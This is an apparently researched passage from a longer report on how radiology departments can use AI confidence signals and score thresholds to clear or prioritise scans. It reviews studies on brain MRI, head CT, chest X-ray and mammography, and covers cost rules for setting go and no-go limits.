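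### Confidence that follows the answer

Gemma-4-12B's average confidence was 0.969 when it correctly reported a tumour and 0.970 when it wrongly reported one. When it answered "no", the average was 0.905 whether the answer was right or wrong. Its average confidence therefore depended on which answer it gave and hardly at all on whether that answer was correct. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues reported these averages for four models, and in all four, confidence differed more between "yes" and "no" answers than between right and wrong ones.

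They separate the two effects with a formula. Let c be the confidence, and let z be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The share of "yes" answers is q, and the mean confidences of "yes" and "no" answers are μ₁ and μ₀. PPV and NPV are the shares of "yes" and "no" answers that are right. Then

Cov(c, z) = q(1 − q)(μ₁ − μ₀)(PPV − NPV) + q·Cov(c, z | yes) + (1 − q)·Cov(c, z | no)

The covariance on the left is positive when right answers tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. The first term on the right comes entirely from the choice between "yes" and "no". The other two terms measure whether confidence separates right from wrong among cases given the same answer. Without that separation, a gate can only favour one answer over the other.

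For Gemma-4-12B, the first term is about +0.006 on the patients and −0.016 on the volunteers, though both figures are approximate because the mean confidences combine the two groups. The model was more confident when it answered "yes". Among the patients, 83% of its "yes" answers were right, compared with 44% of its "no" answers, so its confidence appeared to track correctness. Among the volunteers, every "yes" was wrong, so higher confidence went with wrong answers. The correlation between confidence and correctness changed sign between the two groups for all eight models, though for two of them it was close to zero.

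A rule that ignores confidence can do better than the confidence gate. Accepting every "yes" from Gemma-4-12B kept 51.9% of the patients' slices with under 20% errors, more than any confidence threshold did. For MedGemma-4B, accepting every "yes" kept 35.2%, while the gate kept nothing. MedGemma-4B appears to be more confident in its "no" answers, but only 38% of them were right. Recalibrating the "yes" and "no" answers separately would change their ranking by confidence, but most of the benefit would come from knowing which answer is more reliable in that group of patients.

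### Why healthy volunteers are a poor test

Healthy volunteers have no tumours, so the only possible mistake on their scans is a false "yes", and a model that always answered "no" would make no mistakes. InternVL2.5-8B met the 5% error target on the volunteers without deferring any slices, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B did the same at the 20% target. On the patients, InternVL2.5-8B missed 58% of positive slices and Qwen2.5-VL-7B missed 96%. A hospital that tested its gate on healthy volunteers could therefore choose a model because it rarely reports a tumour.

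Ordinary differences between hospitals cause a milder version of the problem. Sabbaghziarani and colleagues recalculated the patients' results as if only 10% of the slices were positive, keeping each model's sensitivity and specificity the same. The share of Gemma-4-12B's "yes" answers that were wrong rose from 17% to 81%. By the same arithmetic, the share of its "no" answers that were wrong would fall from 56% to 6%, but the model would still miss 38% of the positive slices.

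The study tested eight models, all small by current standards, on one slice of one image type at a time, whereas a radiologist reads a whole MRI examination with several image types. The outlines were based on several image types together, so some of the marked changes may have been invisible on the slice shown, and no radiologist read the slices as displayed. To check whether this affected the results, the researchers reran four models on slices with large lesions and on negative slices far from any outline. None of the four had a usable set at 5% errors. But at 20%, the share of slices GLM-4.6V-Flash kept rose from 2.5% to 56%, so the results at looser targets depend heavily on which slices are in the test.

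### Second opinions from other networks

A different approach is to compare the model's answer with answers from separately trained models. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) did this for a commercial classifier that detects bleeding in the brain. They trained five networks of different designs for the same task, using up to 18,370 CT studies, and counted how many agreed with the classifier on each of 2,919 other studies. This method, called the Ensembled Monitoring Model, needs only the classifier's final answer, which is useful because vendors rarely give access to anything else.

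All five networks agreed with the product on 1,617 studies, or 55%. The product was wrong on 8.5% of those (138 studies), compared with 20% of the whole collection, so its answer was more likely to be right when the networks all agreed with it. The networks usually all agreed on obvious bleeds and clearly normal brains, and tended to disagree on faint bleeds and look-alikes such as calcium deposits.

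When the product is used to clear scans, the main concern is missed bleeds. The study's counts imply that it labeled 1,604 scans "no bleed" and that 60 of these, or 3.7%, had one. If a department cleared only the 868 "no bleed" scans on which the networks fully agreed, it would still miss 21 bleeds, or 2.4%. That rule would send almost half of the "no bleed" scans back to a reader, including nearly two-thirds of those with a missed bleed. Most of the remaining bleeds were so faint that all six networks missed them, so adding more networks of the same kind may not help much. About 29% of the scans in the study showed a bleed, so a smaller share of "no bleed" labels would be wrong in a clinic where bleeding is rarer.

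In Fang and colleagues' design, a radiologist still reads every scan and uses the agreement to decide how far to trust the product. With radiologists' advice, the team set a stricter rule for doubting a "no bleed" answer (none of the five agree) than for doubting a "bleed" answer (at most two agree). At a prevalence of 5%, warnings about "bleed" answers improved accuracy by a relative 38% with very few false alarms. Warnings about "no bleed" answers improved it by only 0.41%, with a false-alarm rate of 1.4%.

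*AT-CXR* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) combines several checks in a system that looks for pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) on chest X-rays. A classifier estimates the probability of oedema, and a separate calculation measures how much the film differs from a reference collection. If the film is unusual or the probability is inconclusive, the system can't accept the answer yet, but it can rerun the classifier on slightly altered copies of the film to see whether the answer is stable, or take a vote among four classifiers. If doubt remains, a vision-language model suggests an answer and the film goes to a human. In one version fixed rules choose the next check, and in another a language model does.

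With an error rate of up to 5% allowed, the version run by a language model could accept 98.9% of films, while single classifiers could accept 59% to 69%. That is a much better result than any other in this section, but most of it comes from the system's accuracy rather than from choosing well which films to defer. The system was right on 95.3% of all films, so it could accept nearly all of them and stay within 5%. That accuracy is surprisingly high, because the four classifiers were each right on only 86% to 88% of films. A majority vote among them would reach about 95% only if their mistakes were independent, which is unlikely for networks trained on the same images.

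The test also used only 1,000 films from one public collection, half of them with oedema. A check for unusual films could catch something like the unfamiliar implant described earlier, but a test on films from a single source provides little evidence of that.

### Asking the same question fifteen times

A language model can also be compared with itself. Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 each question 15 times, with a setting that makes the answers vary. The model then sorted its own answers into groups with the same meaning. If Pₖ is the share of answers in group k, the discrete semantic entropy is

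entropy = −Σ Pₖ log₁₀ Pₖ

It is 0 when all 15 answers mean the same thing and about 1.18 when they all differ. On 706 questions about radiology images, GPT-4o was right 51.7% of the time. When the researchers kept only questions with an entropy of 0.3 or less, 334 remained and accuracy rose to 76.3%. GPT-4.1 went from 54.8% to 68.3% on 499 questions. (The paper prints 63.8%, but its results for the two datasets give 68.3%.)

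Much of the gain in accuracy comes from dropping the hard kinds of question. One of the two datasets had 125 questions each on the type of scan, the imaging plane, the organ and the abnormality. GPT-4o was right on 82% of the scan-type questions and 14% of the abnormality questions, and the filter kept 114 scan-type questions and 11 abnormality questions. If accuracy within each kind had stayed the same, this change in the mix would have raised overall accuracy from 59% to about 73%. It rose to 79%, so about two-thirds of the improvement came from the mix.

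A routing system mainly needs answers about abnormalities, and the filter did badly on those. Of the abnormality questions the filter kept, GPT-4o answered 4 of 11 correctly and GPT-4.1 answered 3 of 31. Both models are old by now and newer ones should know more, but measuring confidence by repetition may also fail with better models, because a model that makes the same mistake 15 times has an entropy of 0.

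The threshold of 0.3 would also be almost useless for yes-or-no questions. With only two possible answers, entropy can't exceed 0.301, and a split of nine "yes" to six "no" gives 0.292, which is still below the threshold. A department would have to choose a much lower threshold. Wienholt and colleagues put the cost at about $0.72 per question, or $14.40 for a scan with 20 questions. Most of that pays for comparing the meanings of free-text answers, which wouldn't be necessary with fixed yes-or-no answers.

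### Nine ways to measure confidence

Khanmohammadi and colleagues compared nine confidence measures on five open-weight vision-language models. Two came from the probabilities the model assigns to the words of its answer, much like the question scores described earlier. For another three, the researchers asked the model to assess itself. The other four were probes, small classifiers trained to predict whether a model's answer was right from its internal activity. The researchers trained the probes only on everyday photographs, so the medical images were a hard test. Another language model marked the answers.

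The best results were on SLAKE, a set of questions about CT, MRI and X-ray images. With an error rate of 20% among accepted answers, a probe called BICR could accept 34.6% of all answers, and with an error rate of 10% it could accept 12.1%. One of the self-assessments could accept nearly as many, 29.5% and 10.1%. At the 20% error rate, BICR could accept 4.5% of answers on a broader collection of medical images and none on pathology slides.

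The models' accuracy limits these figures. As in the brain MRI example, even a measure that ranked every right answer above every wrong one could accept at most accuracy / (1 − allowed error) of the answers. The models were right on 60.9% of SLAKE questions and 39.5% of pathology questions, so with 20% errors allowed, the most any measure could accept was 76% on SLAKE and 49% on pathology. The confidence measures accepted less than half of that maximum on SLAKE and almost none of it on pathology.

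The type of question also mattered. Within SLAKE, with the same 20% error allowance, a gate could accept every answer about the type of scan but none about whether something was abnormal. This matches the pattern in Wienholt and colleagues' results.

To flag answers that ignore the scan, BICR's designers trained it to give a low score when the model's internal activity barely changes after a blank image replaces the real one. On SLAKE, BICR's confidence was 7.4 percentage points lower for questions that general knowledge can answer than for questions that need the image, compared with 2.2 points for the self-assessment. The difference is in the right direction but small, and Khanmohammadi and colleagues say that no current measure reliably detects such answers.

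### When a radiologist has already described the finding

Stated confidence did much better in *ConfTriage*, where the language model assessed lung nodules from text instead of images. Software turned radiologists' ratings of each nodule, such as its size and the sharpness of its edge, into a sentence, and the model read it and gave a confidence. After Platt scaling, the system accepted the model's answer if the probability of cancer was at least 0.78 or at most 0.22. That covered 76.5% of 955 nodules, and an image-trained network, rather than a clinician, decided the rest. The combined error rate was 13.1%, compared with 17.0% for the best language model alone and 14.9% for the network alone.

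Before recalibration, the same cut-offs accepted only 65.5% of nodules. The share changed because recalibration moved scores across fixed cut-offs, which is consistent with the earlier point about order. A department could have got much the same effect by moving the cut-offs instead.

The task was also easier than deciding whether an unread scan needs a radiologist. Radiologists had already found and described each nodule, and when the language models received simple image statistics instead of these descriptions, they did little better than guessing. The models' answers were checked against radiologists' opinions about malignancy rather than laboratory results. The researchers also left out nodules with a middling rating, which are probably the hardest cases for a gate.

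### What makes a signal good enough to act on

The table compares the studies that allow a figure for the accepted answers alone. The tasks differ too much for a ranking of methods.

| Signal and task | Error if every answer is accepted | Coverage | Error among accepted answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Stated confidence of Gemma-4-12B, tumour on MRI slices | 36% | 24% | up to 10% |
| BICR, questions on CT, MRI and X-ray | 39% | 12% | up to 10% |
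| Semantic entropy with GPT-4o, mixed questions | 48% | 47% | 24% |
| Agreement of five networks, bleeding on CT | 20% | 55% | 8.5% |
| AT-CXR, oedema on chest X-rays | 5% | 99% | up to 5% |

The two systems with the best results started with the most accurate answers, and they also checked those answers with other networks. The checking probably helped, since agreement among Fang and colleagues' networks more than halved the error rate. But both systems look for a single finding and need many labelled scans. A department with 20 questions would need networks for each one, and if it had them, it might do better to route scans by the networks' scores and leave out the language model.

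The figures are also for single answers, while a department routes whole scans. If a gate accepts 95% of the answers to each of 20 questions, and deferrals are independent, only 36% of scans will have all 20 answers accepted. In practice, deferrals would probably cluster on difficult scans, so more scans would have every answer accepted, but the share would still be below 95%.

Before using any confidence signal to clear scans, a department should test it separately for each question, using only the model's "no" answers and enough diseased scans to count the misses. It should also compare accepting only the high-confidence "no" answers with accepting every "no". A signal will not pass this test if it is only higher for easy questions, or for whichever answer is usually right locally.

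A weaker signal can still be useful as an override that keeps a scan in the human queue when confidence is low, because its errors then waste some reading time but do no other harm. Letting high confidence alone clear a scan is more dangerous, because a poor signal can leave a tumour or a bleed unread. None of these studies has shown a language model's confidence to be good enough for that use.

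## How clinicians choose the go and no-go limits

When a department sets a go limit, it decides how much missed disease it will accept in return for fewer readings. It can look for the best balance of sensitivity and specificity, fix a minimum sensitivity, aim for a certain workload, or cap how much missed disease clearing scans can add to what radiologists already miss. These methods can give very different limits for the same scans.

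### Four limits from one set of mammograms

*A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (Bernstein, Chung and colleagues, 2026) works out what would have happened at each possible go limit on 114,229 screening mammograms from one US centre. Doctors diagnosed breast cancer within 12 months of 864 of these examinations, or 0.76%. Radiologists had recalled the patient after 716 of them and missed the other 148. Mirai, an open-source image classifier, scored every examination for the risk of cancer within a year, and the researchers counted the examinations and cancers on either side of each limit.

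The table applies the four methods to counts from Bernstein and colleagues. They calculated the limit for Youden's J, the usual measure of balance between sensitivity and specificity. The other three targets are examples.

| Method | Target | Go limit | Scans cleared | Cancers among them | Of those, recalled by radiologists |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Best balance | highest Youden's J | 0.20 | 75% | 223 | 141 |
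| Fixed sensitivity | retain at least 95% of cancers | 0.04 | 29% | 31 | 18 |
| Workload target | clear at least half of scans | 0.09 | 53% | 109 | 65 |
| Cap on extra missed disease | lose at most 1 detected cancer per 10,000 scans | 0.03 | 21% | 17 | 11 |

A fixed sensitivity is easy to state and to compare between products, and researchers who test clearing on chest X-rays often start from one. But it counts every cancer among the cleared scans as a miss, including those that radiologists also missed. At a limit of 0.04, radiologists had also missed 13 of the 31 cancers among the cleared scans. Perfect sensitivity is also unattainable here, since even a limit of 0.02, which cleared only 10% of the scans, cleared three that showed cancer.

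A department that sets the limit to meet a workload target is responding to its staff shortage, and it accepts however many misses result. If scan volume grows and the department wants its radiologists to read no more than before, it has to keep raising the limit, which puts patients at greater risk. The department can instead set the limit by capping extra missed disease, but this takes more work because it has to know which cancers its own radiologists would have found.

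Nobody appears to have published such a table for an aggregated question score.

### When clearing a scan is worth the risk

The cost rule compares what a department risks by clearing one scan with what it spends by reading it. Let p be the probability that the scan shows disease, M the cost of a miss and R the cost of a reading. Clearing the scan has an expected cost of p × M. If a reader would always find the disease, reading it costs R. Clearing is therefore cheaper when

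p × M < R, or p < R / M

If clinicians think one missed cancer is as bad as 1,000 unnecessary readings, they should clear a scan only when its probability of cancer is below 1 in 1,000.

The costs don't have to be in money, since only their ratio matters. R includes both the radiologist's pay for a minute or two and the value of what the radiologist would otherwise have done with the time, so a department with a long backlog of urgent scans can reasonably set R higher and choose a higher go limit.

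Real readers miss some disease and recall some healthy patients. If a reader finds disease with probability s, and recalls a healthy patient with probability f at a cost of A, the rule becomes

clear when p × s × M < R + (1 − p) × f × A

Both changes favour clearing the scan, because a reading is less beneficial if it might miss the disease anyway and riskier if it might lead to a needless biopsy.

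The rule applies to the riskiest scans that the system clears, which are those just under the limit. A false omission rate averages these with the safer scans. In Bernstein and colleagues' data, 0.26% of all mammograms cleared at a limit of 0.20 showed cancer, but the rate was 0.56% among those that scored between 0.19 and 0.20. A department that capped its false omission rate at 0.26% would therefore clear some scans with about twice that risk.

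### Why Youden's J suits screening badly

Youden's J is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, and the limit with the highest J is supposed to be the best. A percentage point of sensitivity counts as much as a percentage point of specificity. Among the 114,229 mammograms, one point of sensitivity is about 9 cancers, and one point of specificity is about 1,134 healthy scans. Choosing a limit by J therefore counts one missed cancer as equal to 131 healthy scans that a radiologist has to read.

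In the cost rule, that is a ratio M / R of 131, which nobody chose. *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) shows that the ratio depends only on the prevalence. If P is the prevalence, one miss counts as (1 − P) / P false alarms under J. That is three false alarms at a prevalence of 25% and one at 50%, while at 75% a false alarm counts three times as much as a miss. The weight given to a miss therefore changes from one population to another, even when the disease and its consequences are the same.

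Smits doesn't reject J altogether, because at low prevalence J puts most of the weight on misses, which can be sensible when a positive result only sends someone to a doctor. When the AI is clearing scans, a false alarm does even less harm, because the scan just gets the reading it would have had anyway. Few clinicians would accept a missed cancer to save 131 of those readings, so J tends to set the go limit too high.

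J also gives odd results when researchers choose a limit on a collection with many cancers. *Optimizing Artificial Intelligence Thresholds for Mammographic Lesion Detection* (Han, Yun and colleagues, 2025) tested Lunit's Insight MMG on 194 mammograms with suspicious findings, 45% of which proved malignant. At that prevalence, maximizing J treats one missed cancer as equal to only 1.2 false alarms. The limit with the highest J was 63 out of 100, which caught 72% of the cancers. When the researchers prioritized sensitivity, they chose 35, which caught 80%. Radiologists had already found a lesion on every mammogram, so neither limit would be suitable for ordinary screening.

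The score that gave the best J also depended on how suspicious the lesions looked to the radiologists. It was 19 for the least suspicious group and 63 for the others. A single limit of 35 would have cleared 41 of the more suspicious lesions, eight of which were malignant.

Guidance on when to use J is inconsistent. Bujang (2026), in *Guidelines for setting cut-off scores in AUC (AUC-GUIDE)*, recommends J when missed disease and false alarms matter equally. But by Smits's argument, J gives them equal weight only when half the population has the disease. Bujang also bases the choice of method partly on the AUC, a measure of how well a test ranks diseased cases above healthy ones, and lists J among the preferred methods for strong tests. A strong test misses less disease at any given workload, but that doesn't make each miss less harmful.

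### The price of each step

To apply the cost rule without estimating probabilities, a department can raise the limit one step at a time and count what each step adds. The table shows this method applied to Bernstein and colleagues' figures. A "detected cancer" is one that led radiologists to recall the patient.

| Go limit raised | Further scans cleared | Further detected cancers lost | Scans cleared per cancer lost |
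|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.02 to 0.03 | 12,759 | 9 | 1,418 |
| 0.03 to 0.04 | 9,520 | 7 | 1,360 |
| 0.04 to 0.05 | 7,561 | 12 | 630 |
| 0.05 to 0.06 | 6,007 | 10 | 601 |
| 0.19 to 0.20 | 1,430 | 6 | 238 |

Clinicians who would accept one missed cancer only if it saved at least 1,000 readings would stop at 0.04, because the next step saves only 630 readings per lost cancer. The last step up to 0.20 saves only 238. The average for the whole policy at 0.20 is 604, similar to the figure for the step from 0.05 to 0.06, because it includes the early steps, which save many more readings per lost cancer.

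Each row depends on a dozen cancers or fewer, so sampling error is large. The step from 0.06 to 0.07, for example, saves 844 readings per cancer, more than the step before it. Wider steps give steadier estimates of 507 readings per cancer between 0.05 and 0.10, and 323 between 0.10 and 0.20.

These prices leave out a real benefit of clearing, which is that it spares some healthy women a recall. Fan, Thompson and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices*, include it. They are mostly scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical software. When researchers take radiologists' past decisions and remove the scans that software would have cleared, sensitivity can only fall and specificity can only rise. Comparing the two therefore can't settle whether the change is an improvement. Fan and colleagues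 combine them with a ratio called relative utility:

relative utility = (benefit of recalling a patient with cancer rather than missing her) / (benefit of not recalling a healthy patient rather than recalling her)

For US screening they use 162, a figure from earlier work on how US radiologists trade off missed cancers against false recalls in practice. It assumes that radiologists make this trade-off correctly. For European double reading, Fan and colleagues estimated 111. Both figures weigh false recalls against missed cancers, but neither includes the value of a saved reading.

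On a US collection of 26,540 mammograms, their index of utility fell by 2% when software cleared 30% of patients, by 7% at 50% and by 13% at 70%. On the Norwegian screening data described earlier, it fell by 2%, 3% and 11% when the software cleared the same shares of patients. The index is zero if nobody is recalled, so an 11% fall is a loss of about a ninth of screening's net benefit. Fan and colleagues suggest that the saved reading time might make up for the smaller losses.

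Their ratio of 162 false recalls to one cancer can be applied to Bernstein and colleagues' data to work out how much the saved readings would need to be worth. At a limit of 0.05, clearing loses 30 detected cancers and avoids 2,444 false recalls. By that ratio, the lost cancers equal 4,860 false recalls, 2,416 more than clearing avoids. The 41,127 saved readings make up the difference if 17 of them are worth as much as one avoided false recall. That seems plausible, since a false recall brings more imaging, worry and sometimes a biopsy. To justify raising the limit from 0.19 to 0.20, fewer than two saved readings would have to be worth one avoided false recall, which is much harder to defend.

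Bernstein and colleagues object that relative utilities are hard to define and hard to justify ethically or economically. They are right that 162 is a shaky number. But every go limit implies some exchange rate between missed disease and reading time, and stating that rate makes it easier to challenge.

### Cancers that radiologists would have missed anyway

Bernstein and colleagues use three versions of the false omission rate, which differ in the cancers they count:

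- The gross rate is the ordinary false omission rate, with every cancer among the cleared scans.
- The net rate counts only those that radiologists had recalled, since the others would have gone undetected at screening anyway.
- The adjusted net rate also subtracts any extra cancers that readers find among the retained scans because the system has removed the rest.

(A key in the paper labels the counts differently, but its results follow these definitions.)

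| Go limit | Scans cleared | Gross | Net | Adjusted, if readers find 30% of previously missed cancers |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.05 | 41,127 | 49 (0.12%) | 30 (0.07%) | −9 (−0.02%) |
| 0.20 | 85,220 | 223 (0.26%) | 141 (0.17%) | 121 (0.14%) |

The net rate is the fairest measure of what clearing changes, provided the record of recalls is sound, but it depends on how good the local radiologists are. If they miss a lot of cancers, many of those among the cleared scans count as ones they would have missed anyway, and clearing looks safer than it would in a better department.

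The paper's most attractive result, a 36% caseload reduction with "no additional missed cancers", comes from an adjusted rate of 0.05. The retained scans include 129 cancers that radiologists originally missed. If readers now found 30% of these, the 39 extra cancers would be enough to make up for the 30 missed in the cleared scans.

The 30% is a hypothetical figure that nobody measured, and Bernstein and colleagues also show results for 10%, 50% and 70%. At 10%, clearing at 0.05 would mean 17 fewer cancers detected overall, and the department would have to lower its limit to about 0.03 to avoid that loss. At 70%, it could raise the limit to 0.09 without reducing the number detected. The caseload reduction possible without an overall loss of detected cancers therefore ranges from 21% to 53%, depending on the true percentage, which is unknown.

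To break even at a limit of 0.05, readers would have to find 30 of the 129 missed cancers, or about 23%. Breaking even becomes impossible at about 0.12, where 61% of scans are cleared, 93 detected cancers are lost and 91 missed ones remain among the retained scans. Above that limit, readers would find fewer cancers than before even if they caught every one in the retained scans. At 0.20, for example, clearing loses 141 detected cancers and leaves only 66 missed ones to find. Some cancers diagnosed within the year were probably invisible on the mammogram, so the practical limit is below 0.12.

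Even if the gains really did balance the losses, one could object that different women gain and lose, and that ordinary reading found the cancer in each of the 30. A department may also be able to get the extra detections without clearing any scans. If readers do better because they know the software flagged a scan as suspicious, the department could tell them so and still have every scan read. But part of the gain might come from having fewer scans to read, which requires either clearing scans or adding staff.

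### How readers change when they see only retained scans

The best evidence for extra detections comes from the Swedish reader study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues. Three breast radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, without being told the proportion. They recalled 81% of the women with cancer, compared with 61% recalled by other radiologists in the original screening. Specificity fell from 98% to 67%, so they also recalled a third of the healthy women.

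The original readers missed 147 cancers and the study's readers missed 72, a net reduction of about half, well above the 23% needed to break even at 0.05. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the readers gradually noticed how many cancers there were and, without realising it, began to recall women on weaker evidence.

The comparison with clearing is weak, however, because clearing barely changes what a reader sees. In Bernstein and colleagues' data, a go limit of 0.05 raises the share of scans with cancer from 0.76% to 1.1%, and a limit of 0.20 raises it to 2.2%. A radiologist is unlikely to notice the difference between one cancer in 130 scans and one in 90, let alone react as strongly as they would to one in two. Knowing that software had already removed the safest scans might change a reader's behaviour more, but the Swedish study didn't test that.

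If readers did become more suspicious, they would also recall more healthy women. Clearing at 0.05 avoids 2,444 false recalls, but the retained scans include about 72,000 from women without cancer. If the recall rate among these women rose by 3.4 percentage points, the added false recalls would cancel out those avoided. In the Swedish study, specificity fell by 31 percentage points.

The same radiologists read the mammograms again at least six weeks later with the AI's scores and marks on screen. Sensitivity dropped to 75% and specificity rose to 86%. They detected 16 additional cancers but missed 39 they had found the first time. The first and second readers together changed 168 assessments from suspicious to normal after seeing the AI's result, and a third of those changes were wrong. The software's threshold suited ordinary screening, and seeing its results moved the readers towards the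 sensitivity and specificity of that setting. A department that relies on extra detections among retained scans should therefore be careful about also showing readers a reassuring score.

Bernstein and colleagues propose measuring the effect directly. The same radiologists would read a set of scans without AI, and again with the list shortened at several go limits. The department or regulator could then use the measured share in the adjusted rate instead of the 30%. They expect that share to vary with the go limit, so measuring it at only one limit would not be enough.

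### When the software and the radiologist agree

How many detected cancers a go limit costs also depends on whether the software and the radiologists miss the same ones. Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*, work out this dependence. An ROC curve plots a test's sensitivity against its false-alarm rate as the threshold moves. With clearing, a patient is recalled only if the software retains the scan and the radiologist then finds it suspicious enough. For a go limit t and a radiologist's threshold x,

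combined sensitivity = P(AI score > t and radiologist's suspicion > x, given disease)

The combined false-alarm rate is the same probability for healthy patients. Mastrianni and colleagues calculate both using copulas, functions that link two sets of scores and let the strength of the link vary without changing either set's distribution. They prove that the area under the combined curve grows as the software and the radiologist agree more on diseased scans, and shrinks as they agree more on healthy ones.

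If the same cancers are hard for both the software and the radiologist to detect, most of the cancers that the software clears are ones the radiologist would have missed anyway. If their readings of healthy scans differ, the software clears many patients whom the radiologist would have recalled unnecessarily.

Bernstein and colleagues' counts show the first effect. If the software's errors at 0.20 had been unrelated to the radiologists' errors, clearing would have lost about 185 detected cancers, but it lost 141. A department that multiplies two published sensitivities, as if the errors were independent, will usually overestimate the loss.

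Mastrianni and colleagues tested their curves on three collections of mammograms. In a Swedish collection, the software was better than a single radiologist, and the two agreed strongly on cancers (correlation of 0.67) but hardly at all on healthy scans (0.07). A limit that cleared half the healthy scans lowered sensitivity by at most 0.2 percentage points in any breast density group and raised specificity by four to seven points. In a US collection, the software was weaker than the radiologists and agreed with them less on cancers (0.40). Clearing half the healthy scans there cut sensitivity from 76% to 70%.

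The theory matched the data well, but no radiologist in these tests read a shortened list. The researchers took existing assessments and changed those for low-scoring scans to negative. The match therefore supports the model of agreement but does not show how readers would react to clearing. Mastrianni and colleagues say that the reading threshold is unlikely to stay fixed in practice, and suggest using the whole curve to see where a department could end up if its readers became more or less suspicious.

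### Choosing the no-go limit

For the no-go limit, the main drawback is that priority scans delay the scans they overtake. Moving a scan to the front is worthwhile when the probability of urgent disease, multiplied by the harm an ordinary wait would then cause, is greater than the harm from delaying the others. The limit also has to keep the priority list short enough for radiologists to read promptly.

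Bernstein and colleagues didn't study a no-go limit, but their counts show the trade-off.

| No-go limit | Share of scans given priority | Share of all cancers among them | Priority scans that show cancer |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.30 | 16% | 64% | 3% |
| 0.50 | 6% | 45% | 6% |
| 0.70 | 1% | 24% | 17% |

A limit of 0.30 makes 97 of every 100 priority scans false alarms, and a limit of 0.70 leaves three-quarters of all cancers off the priority list. Clinicians might accept many false alarms for a collapsed lung, where hours matter, but they have less reason to for a screening mammogram.

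Using two limits can also lower the proportion of scans in the ordinary queue that show cancer. With a go limit of 0.05 and a no-go limit of 0.50, 66,379 scans would remain in that queue, and 426 of them (0.64%) would show cancer, compared with 0.76% before any routing. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues expect readers to become less sensitive when few scans on their list show cancer. If they are right, a department with two limits could miss more of the cancers in its ordinary queue, whereas the adjusted rate assumes that readers of retained scans find more.

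### Who decides, and what people say they would accept

No published study appears to have followed a group of clinicians as they set a go limit for real patients. In a few studies, people said what error rate they would accept from AI, but their answers are less useful than they seem.

*Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) describes a poll at a Copenhagen hospital that had just introduced software for diagnosing knee osteoarthritis. After the software misclassified its first patient, the team realised that it had never agreed on how many errors were acceptable. At a morning conference, 44 radiologists, radiographers, secretaries and administrators accepted an average error rate of 6.8% for AI and 11.3% for humans. The team excluded one more person, who would have accepted 80% for AI. In an earlier test, the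 software had been wrong 13% of the time, which is above the staff's average limit for AI, and human readers had disagreed with experts in 10% to 14% of cases, which is around the limit for humans.

Clinicians can't use a total error rate like this to set a go limit, because it counts missed disease and false alarms together. A screening programme that cleared every mammogram without anyone reading it would have an error rate of 0.76%, far below the Danish staff's 6.8%, and its negative predictive value would also look good.

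Comparing AI with a specialist can also mislead. In *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence*, 64.1% of respondents wanted software for disease screening to perform better than the average specialist, and about a fifth of the radiologists and radiation oncologists wanted it to perform better than the best one. In Bernstein and colleagues' data, Mirai with a limit of 0.11 would exceed the average specialist on sensitivity, because it retains 84% of cancers and the radiologists had found 83%. But a cancer is found only if the software retains the scan and the radiologist then detects the cancer. If the readers behaved as before, the software and radiologists together would find only 73%.

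Patients may set a stricter standard. Women interviewed in Sweden for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* accepted missed cancers much more readily from radiologists than from AI, because they expect people to make mistakes and technology to work. Two also gave the reason that a software fault can repeat across many patients, while one radiologist's bad day affects only a few. This is a good reason to set the go limit lower than the cost rule does, since the rule treats every miss as a separate event.

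Bernstein and colleagues leave the choice of limit to several groups, and the factors they list include institutional risk tolerance, the law, the supply of radiologists and patients' preferences. Each group knows something the others don't. Radiologists know which findings the software tends to miss. The doctors who order the scans know what happens after a normal report, and whether a patient with a missed cancer would soon return or wait two years for the next screening. Managers know what else the reading time could be used for. Patients bear the harm of a miss, so they should help decide how many scans radiologists should read to avoid one.

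The order of the discussion probably also matters. If the group first hears that a limit of 0.20 would remove 75% of the work, it may look for reasons to accept the missed cancers. It would be safer to agree first on how many extra readings are justified to avoid one missed cancer, and then look up the matching limit.

### Putting the limit in writing

Under Bujang's checklist, researchers state the purpose of the test, which error is more harmful, why they chose the cut-off, and its sensitivity and specificity with their uncertainty. The checklist comes from one author's review of 16 studies, and nobody seems to have tested whether it leads to better decisions. Recording the reasons for a limit is still sensible, because the people who inherit it may otherwise not know whether it came from a safety calculation or a staff shortage.

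A go limit needs more detail than a research cut-off. An invented entry for breast screening, using Bernstein and colleagues' figures, might say:

- **Score:** clear examinations with a Mirai score of 0.04 or lower, from software version 0.5.0 only.
- **Eligible patients:** women at routine screening with no symptoms, no implants and no previous breast cancer, and with all standard views available.
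- **Overrides:** send the scan to a radiologist if the image is poor, the score is missing or the woman has reported a lump.
- **Reason:** the group values one missed cancer at 1,000 readings.
- **Expected result:** 29% of scans cleared, and about 16 detected cancers lost per 100,000 examinations.
- **Review:** in six months, or sooner if the software, the scanners or the patients change.

Bernstein and colleagues don't recommend any limit, and these figures might not hold at another hospital. The software version matters because an update can change the scores while the limit stays at 0.04. The list of eligible patients keeps the system from clearing kinds of scans that the original counts didn't cover. Reviewers can compare the system's results with the expected result. If the system starts clearing 45% of scans instead of 29%, they know that something has changed even before anyone finds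 a missed cancer.

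## Fitting the limits to local patients

A limit for clearing scans that is safe at one hospital can be unsafe at another that uses the same software. The second hospital may see more disease, or its scanners and patients may produce different scores. A department therefore has to test the limit on its own patients before using it to clear scans, and it needs thousands of patients to show that misses are rare.

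### The same software in two places

Suppose two buyers use a system with 99% sensitivity and 45% specificity at its go limit. One takes chest X-rays for family doctors, and 5% of its patients have disease. The other is a chest hospital, where 40% do. The table shows what happens to 10,000 scans at each site.

| | Family doctors' patients | Chest hospital |
|---|---:|---:|
| Scans that show disease | 500 | 4,000 |
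| Diseased scans cleared | 5 | 40 |
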